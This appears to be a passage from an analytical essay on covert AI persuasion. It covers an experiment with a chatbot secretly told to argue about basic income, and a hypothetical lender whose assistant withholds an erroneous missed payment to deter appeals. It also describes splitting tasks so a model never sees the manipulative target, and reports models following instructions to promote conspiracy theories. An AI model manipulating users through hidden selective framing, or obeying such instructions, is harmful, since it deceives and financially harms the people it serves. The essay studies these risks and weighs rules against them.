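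| How much more people thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The open conversation was about ten times as effective. The last row is the most relevant to disclosure, because people could plainly tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway.

The hidden instruction was also slightly noticeable, as people in the hidden-instruction group found the chatbot a little more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They still trusted it about as much as the others did. Velez and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies which suggest that suspicion makes such persuasion less effective. In one, language models persuaded people less when the models seemed politically biased. In the other, a short lesson in AI literacy helped protect people from being persuaded.

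### Why the hidden argument was weaker

The two treatments differed in much more than secrecy, so their results don't show that secrecy itself makes persuasion weak. The hidden chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news stories and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of users still never encountered it.

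Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Among people who had at least one such conversation because of the instruction, the estimated effect was 0.068, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats offered more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but their views changed no more.

Timing may also have mattered. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation only immediately afterward. The effect of the hidden argument was larger among people who had discussed a suitable topic in the previous 24 hours, but the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, and these people may have differed in other ways.

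The most likely explanation is that one or two sentences can't contain much of an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots are most persuasive when they supply many facts. A chatbot that must avoid suspicion can't do this, because a long list of statistics about basic income would look odd in an answer about a household budget.

Open influence may therefore be stronger than hidden influence. Secrecy may stop people from preparing objections, but it also limits how often a system can raise a subject, how long it can talk about it and how hard it can push. An open persuader has none of these limits, but it needs a willing listener. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

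Dense argument has another drawback, because the methods that made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Open persuasion may therefore do more harm to people's beliefs than hidden influence, even though it is easier to recognise. But a fact-checker can examine the many specific claims it contains. With hidden influence, each remark may be reasonable on its own, and an auditor would have to compare many conversations to find the pattern.

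A hidden selection of explanations could have a larger effect than 0.034. The chatbot could try to steer people only after they mentioned money or jobs, whereas a patient deciding on a treatment has asked for information about that decision. X-Selector likewise had a chance to influence decisions on every trading day. The pilot on social media is a closer comparison, because people had come to discuss the subject and didn't know about the instruction. Its effect was five times as large as that of the eight-week campaign, although the topics and comparison groups differed.

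### How a weak influence can wrong someone

Manipulation can wrong someone without changing their mind, just as reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if the reader finds nothing interesting. This is because most accounts of manipulation concern how an influence works and what the influencer intends, rather than how far anyone's opinion moves. The people who used the chatbot thought they were getting help with a budget or a job application. If a company had given its assistant the same private goal, its users could reasonably object even if their views hadn't changed. In the experiment, the consent form had at least mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information.

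The instruction is also an unusually clear case of indifference to reasons. The chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. The evidence can't favour both conclusions, so the choice of which one to promote clearly didn't depend on it.

A small average change may also include large changes in a few people. If one person in ten moved by 0.34 standard deviations and nobody else moved, the average would be 0.034. Small changes also add up across a population. If a chatbot shifted the votes of 10 million people by 1 percentage point, that would be 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. We can't conclude from the experiment that a chatbot would cause such a shift, because the plausible range ran from 1.6 points opposite to the intended direction to 3.7 points in the intended direction.

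The size of the effect still helps determine how much harm the influence does and how urgently a regulator should act. It also matters when testing whether an explanation leaves people worse at judging something, because an explanation that changes nobody's thinking can hardly damage it.

### Notes on what kind of influence an output exerts

If people benefit from knowing that a system is steering them, the system could tell them each time. A proposal based on Klenk's indifference account would attach notes called explanatory metadata to what a language model writes. These notes would describe how the output is influencing the reader, rather than how the model works. They come in four types: informative, justificatory, causal and precautionary. For the patient who sees A and B, they might read as follows:

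- **Informative:** This screen is meant to encourage you to accept the treatment.
- **Justificatory:** A and B are reasons to expect that it will help.
- **Causal:** The system chose them because it predicted that they would raise your confidence the most.
- **Precautionary:** Two facts that count against the treatment are not on this screen.

The last two would be more useful to her than a general warning that she "might be influenced", because she would know what to look for. However, the proposal is a preliminary framework and leaves measuring and auditing influence for later.

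The notes would first have to be true. A belief-targeted system can produce true notes from its own records of the target, the candidate set and the forecasts, and an auditor can check the notes against those records. An ordinary chatbot has no such records, so it would have to describe its own influence without them, and models' explanations of their own behaviour are often confident and wrong. If a developer let the selection rule choose the notes as well as the facts, the system would look for the wording that least reduces the patient's acceptance.

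The notes would also have to make people better at judging what they see, not just more suspicious. An experiment could show some patients A and B and others A and C, with or without notes. The table shows the beliefs to expect if the notes let patients work out what is missing, and those to expect if the notes only make patients cautious enough to halve the odds they would otherwise have given.

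| Facts shown | No notes | Notes that inform | Notes that only make people cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86% | 60% | 75% |
| A and C | 60% | 60% | 43% |

Researchers who tested only A and B would count both kinds of notes as a success, since both bring the patient closer to 60%. Testing A and C as well would show that the second kind also makes her distrust a fair selection. The researchers should give another group notes of the same length with no useful content, in case any extra text changes people's answers. They should also ask patients what the notes meant and count how many open the missing facts.

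To learn whether patients consent to the selection, researchers would have to let them refuse it. Before seeing any facts, each patient could choose between a short list selected to encourage acceptance and the full list. Neither option should be ticked in advance.

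## What AI developers and European law forbid

A company that profits from a slanted selection of facts has little reason to let people refuse that selection unless a rule requires it to. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules about how their language models may influence people, and the European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems. This section uses a hypothetical lender to show how these rules would apply to belief-targeted explanation.

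A lender's software refuses anyone who scores below 600 points. One applicant, who wants to borrow €10,000 for five years, scores 570. Three things lowered her score. For each one, a user model predicts how likely she is to appeal after reading about it.

| Reason for the refusal | Points lost | Score without it | Forecast chance of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High existing debts | 60 | 630 | 6% |
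| A missed payment on her credit file | 40 | 610 | 25% |
| Only eight months in her current job | 20 | 590 | 4% |

All three reasons are true, because the score depended on them. But the credit file is wrong, because she made the payment on time. If she knew about the entry, she could appeal, have it corrected and get the loan. The lender wants as few appeals as possible, so its assistant tells her only about her short time in the job. She gives up and borrows elsewhere at 18% interest instead of 6%, which costs her about €3,600 more over the five years.

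### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026, it replaced a list of separate principles with a longer text that explains the reasons behind them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*). Anthropic calls the constitution a living document and keeps the latest version on its website.

The January text says Claude should practically never lie to or deceive the people it deals with. Deception includes deliberately giving someone a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements, so the rule covers paltering. Claude also shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or getting around their reasoning. The text suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

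These rules depend on intention and technique, and someone can break them without causing harm. Concealment is a warning sign rather than an offence. The tutor that silently picks facts A and C to bring a patient to the right belief would pass the check, because it could explain its method without embarrassment. The sincere hospital might also pass, because its staff believe that 86% is correct. The check relies on what the influencer believes, a weakness it shares with Noggle's account of trickery.

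The lender's assistant would fail this test, because no lender would want it to add, "We chose this reason because people who read it rarely appeal." Under the January text, businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against its users. So Claude could decline to discuss the score, but it couldn't present the job as the explanation to discourage an appeal. Anthropic also ranks being ethical, which includes honesty, above being helpful to the businesses and people who use Claude. However, it says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

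### OpenAI's rule against steering

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. Naftiko's catalogue entry, *OpenAI Model Spec*, links to a version dated 27 October 2025. OpenAI published a further account of its approach in March 2026.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company's models should help users make their own best decisions, which includes not steering them with an agenda. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, this rules out steering by selective emphasis or by leaving out key perspectives. Maginative's examples are political, such as giving only one side of an argument about taxes. But the 2025 text of the Model Spec also treated deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying, and the missed payment is such information.

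As with Claude's constitution, the rule applies even if nobody is harmed. It is less clear how far a business can override it. OpenAI's instructions take priority over those of developers (here, the lender), which take priority over those of users, and OpenAI says that users and developers can override most of the Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, lists "Do not lie" and the rule on objectivity at the user level, below the developer level.

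OpenAI defends this ranking in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

The lender's freedom would have limits. Maginative reports that developers may give a model a specialised role but may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and that OpenAI can cut off developers who break its policies. A refused applicant who asks why would reasonably take the answer as neutral. The case would be harder to judge if the assistant introduced itself as the lender's representative and said it would give only one of several reasons.

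### The European ban, condition by condition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, a law that binds companies, has banned harmful manipulation since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the wording of this ban unchanged, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change. The amendments added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine for breaking these newer bans as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to manipulation.

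The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) split the ban into four conditions:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
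4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission leaves the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

The lender meets the first condition by using the assistant. On the second, the Commission's examples of "subliminal" techniques go beyond images that flash by too fast to see and include misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people don't notice other content. The lender's assistant seems to do this, although a court might hesitate to call a plainly visible sentence subliminal.

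A purposefully manipulative technique is one designed, or objectively aimed, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. The Commission's examples include highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm or the manipulation. It can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, a point on which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues. A system whose manipulation is merely incidental falls outside this category if the company took suitable precautions against significant harm. The lender can't rely on that exception because it chose the target itself.

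Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission draws on EU consumer law to interpret the ban, and notes that the Court of Justice has ruled that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a consumer's decision. A true but selective explanation can therefore be deceptive. This is probably the easiest way to show that the lender meets the second condition, because telling the applicant only about her job suggests that nothing on her file is worth checking.

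### Would she have appealed?

The third condition requires that the applicant's decision not to appeal be one she wouldn't have made without the technique. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The applicant doesn't know that her file contains a mistake or that the assistant was trying to prevent an appeal.

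The lender might answer that most people don't appeal anyway. It forecasts that 25 in 100 applicants like her would appeal after reading about the missed payment and 4 in 100 after reading about the job, so the assistant's choice of explanation changes what 21 of them do. Regulators normally consider an average member of the affected group, who wouldn't appeal after reading either explanation.

This defence is weaker than it looks. Consumer law's average-person test isn't statistical, so nobody has to prove that a practice changed the decisions of a certain percentage of people. The Commission also allows regulators to consider specific individuals when a system tailors its influence, as this one does. The user model is evidence that the lender expected to prevent appeals.

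### How much harm is significant?

The fourth condition is the hardest to predict because the Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission accepts that the harm can be financial and lists factors to consider, including severity, scale, the person's vulnerability and whether the harm can be undone. An extra €3,600 on a loan of €10,000 would probably count, especially for someone already in debt.

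Other applicants would lose much less. Someone refused €300 of credit for a phone might pay an extra €30 elsewhere. Someone whose file is accurate and whose appeal would have failed might lose nothing. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be significant. A lender could therefore reduce its legal risk by using the assistant only for small loans, where it might prevent thousands of appeals without costing any one person much.

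A separate ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It could apply if the lender singled out people in financial trouble because they rarely appeal, but it also requires significant harm.

### Persuasion that remains lawful

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it explains what the system is for and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information for themselves. Personalised advertising isn't inherently manipulative. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable if people freely agree to them, as in a language course where students know how the techniques are used.

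The lender's assistant hides its purpose, so it doesn't fit this description. It would come closer if it said how it had chosen the reason and showed the other two reasons, as it would under the disclosure rule.

A system can be legal without qualifying as lawful persuasion. The Commission gives the example of a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. It says the chatbot falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts at influence beyond promoting healthy habits. But the Commission itself defines subliminal techniques as hidden, so it is exempting hidden influence because the purpose is good. El-Sayed and colleagues took the opposite view of a similar chatbot.

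### Criticism of the harm threshold

*The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Privacy World, warns that the Commission's guidelines could be read as permitting subliminal manipulation if nobody intends harm, for example when it benefits the user or improves a service. Under the guidelines, however, likely harm is enough for the ban to apply, even if nobody intends it. Hidden influence can still remain legal when it is likely to do people good, or only slight harm, as the post suggests.

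On most philosophical accounts, manipulation can wrong people without harming them, so the ban misses cases that many people would object to. The Commission replies that other laws still apply. EU consumer law forbids misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm. Data protection law requires companies to process personal data fairly and transparently, and the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to use deceptive interface designs.

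The reply is a reasonable defence of the threshold in a law with fines this large. Without a threshold, regulators could treat a mildly slanted product recommendation as the same kind of offence as a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The reply is less convincing as a promise that other laws will cover cases below the threshold. Consumer law protects people's decisions about transactions, and a court would have to decide whether accepting a refusal is such a decision. Consumer law also wouldn't protect someone whom a system steers on a matter unrelated to buying or selling, such as a political opinion. A duty to disclose the selection, with smaller penalties, would suit such cases better than a broader ban.

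### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider bad for their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

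Article 86 has no rule about forecasting an explanation's effect or choosing an explanation for that effect, but it does limit what a lender may leave out. The applicant lost the fewest points for her job and would have failed even without that deduction, so her job can hardly be the only main element. If the lender had to disclose only one main element, the assistant would switch to her debts, with a forecast of 6%, and she still wouldn't hear about the missed payment. But the article refers to main elements in the plural. Either the debts or the missed payment was enough on its own to turn an approval into a refusal, so the best reading requires the lender to disclose both.

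The lender could still choose the order and wording. It could describe the debts in detail and mention the missed payment in half a sentence at the end. It would have more freedom if it used a neural network instead of a points system, since standard explanation methods can identify different features as the most important, and Article 86 doesn't specify which method to use.

The applicant also may not have this right yet. The original start date was 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the July amendments left unchanged any dates they didn't address. The amendments didn't mention Article 86, so it appears to apply. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit-scoring systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that the right doesn't apply until then because its system isn't yet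 classified as high-risk.

The same regulation generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that companies may also keep selling more units of the same model. Read literally, the exemption covers the whole Act apart from the bans, so a lender that keeps its old software without redesigning it might avoid Article 86 for years.

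### Four rules and one assistant

| Rule | What triggers it | Is harm required? | Does it cover true but selective explanations? | Result for the lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Intent to create a false impression, or a technique that exploits weaknesses | No | Yes | Forbidden |
| Model Spec | Steering with an agenda, including by omission | No | Yes | Forbidden, at least if the assistant seems neutral |
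| Article 5(1)(a) | A technique, its aim or effect, and harm | Yes, actual or likely, and significant | Yes, if they mislead | Forbidden if the harm is large enough |
| Article 86 | A high-risk system's part in a decision that seriously affects someone | The person must consider the effect adverse | Only if they omit a main element | Must mention the debts and the missed payment, once the right applies |

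The developers' rules are stricter about selection, but they govern what a model does, and other software may do the selecting. The lender could ask Claude or one of OpenAI's models for three accurate sentences, one about each reason, and have its own software choose which to display. The model would have written nothing misleading and would never receive the forecasts or the target. X-Selector divided the work in much the same way. OpenAI could end the lender's access only if it found out about the selection.

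Splitting the work doesn't help the lender under the AI Act, because the Act applies to the whole system and to the companies that supply and use it. A regulator could also demand the records that would reveal the target. But enforcement usually begins after someone has complained, and this applicant doesn't know she has anything to complain about. A model that refused to write the misleading explanation would protect her immediately.

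### Whether models follow the rules

There is little evidence on how reliably models would refuse. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. The conspiracy experiments are not encouraging, because Claude almost always followed instructions to promote a theory, although GPT-5.2 mostly didn't.

Those instructions openly allowed the models to invent evidence. A lender could give a model a much more innocent-looking instruction, such as "Explain the refusal in one sentence and mention the applicant's time in her job." A model given only this instruction would have no information about the missed payment.

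Researchers could test several versions of the lender's request. One would include all three reasons and an instruction to prevent appeals. Another would include the reasons and an instruction to mention only the job, without saying why. In a third, the applicant would also ask, "Is there anything on my file that I should check?" The researchers could then count how often she learns about the missed payment.
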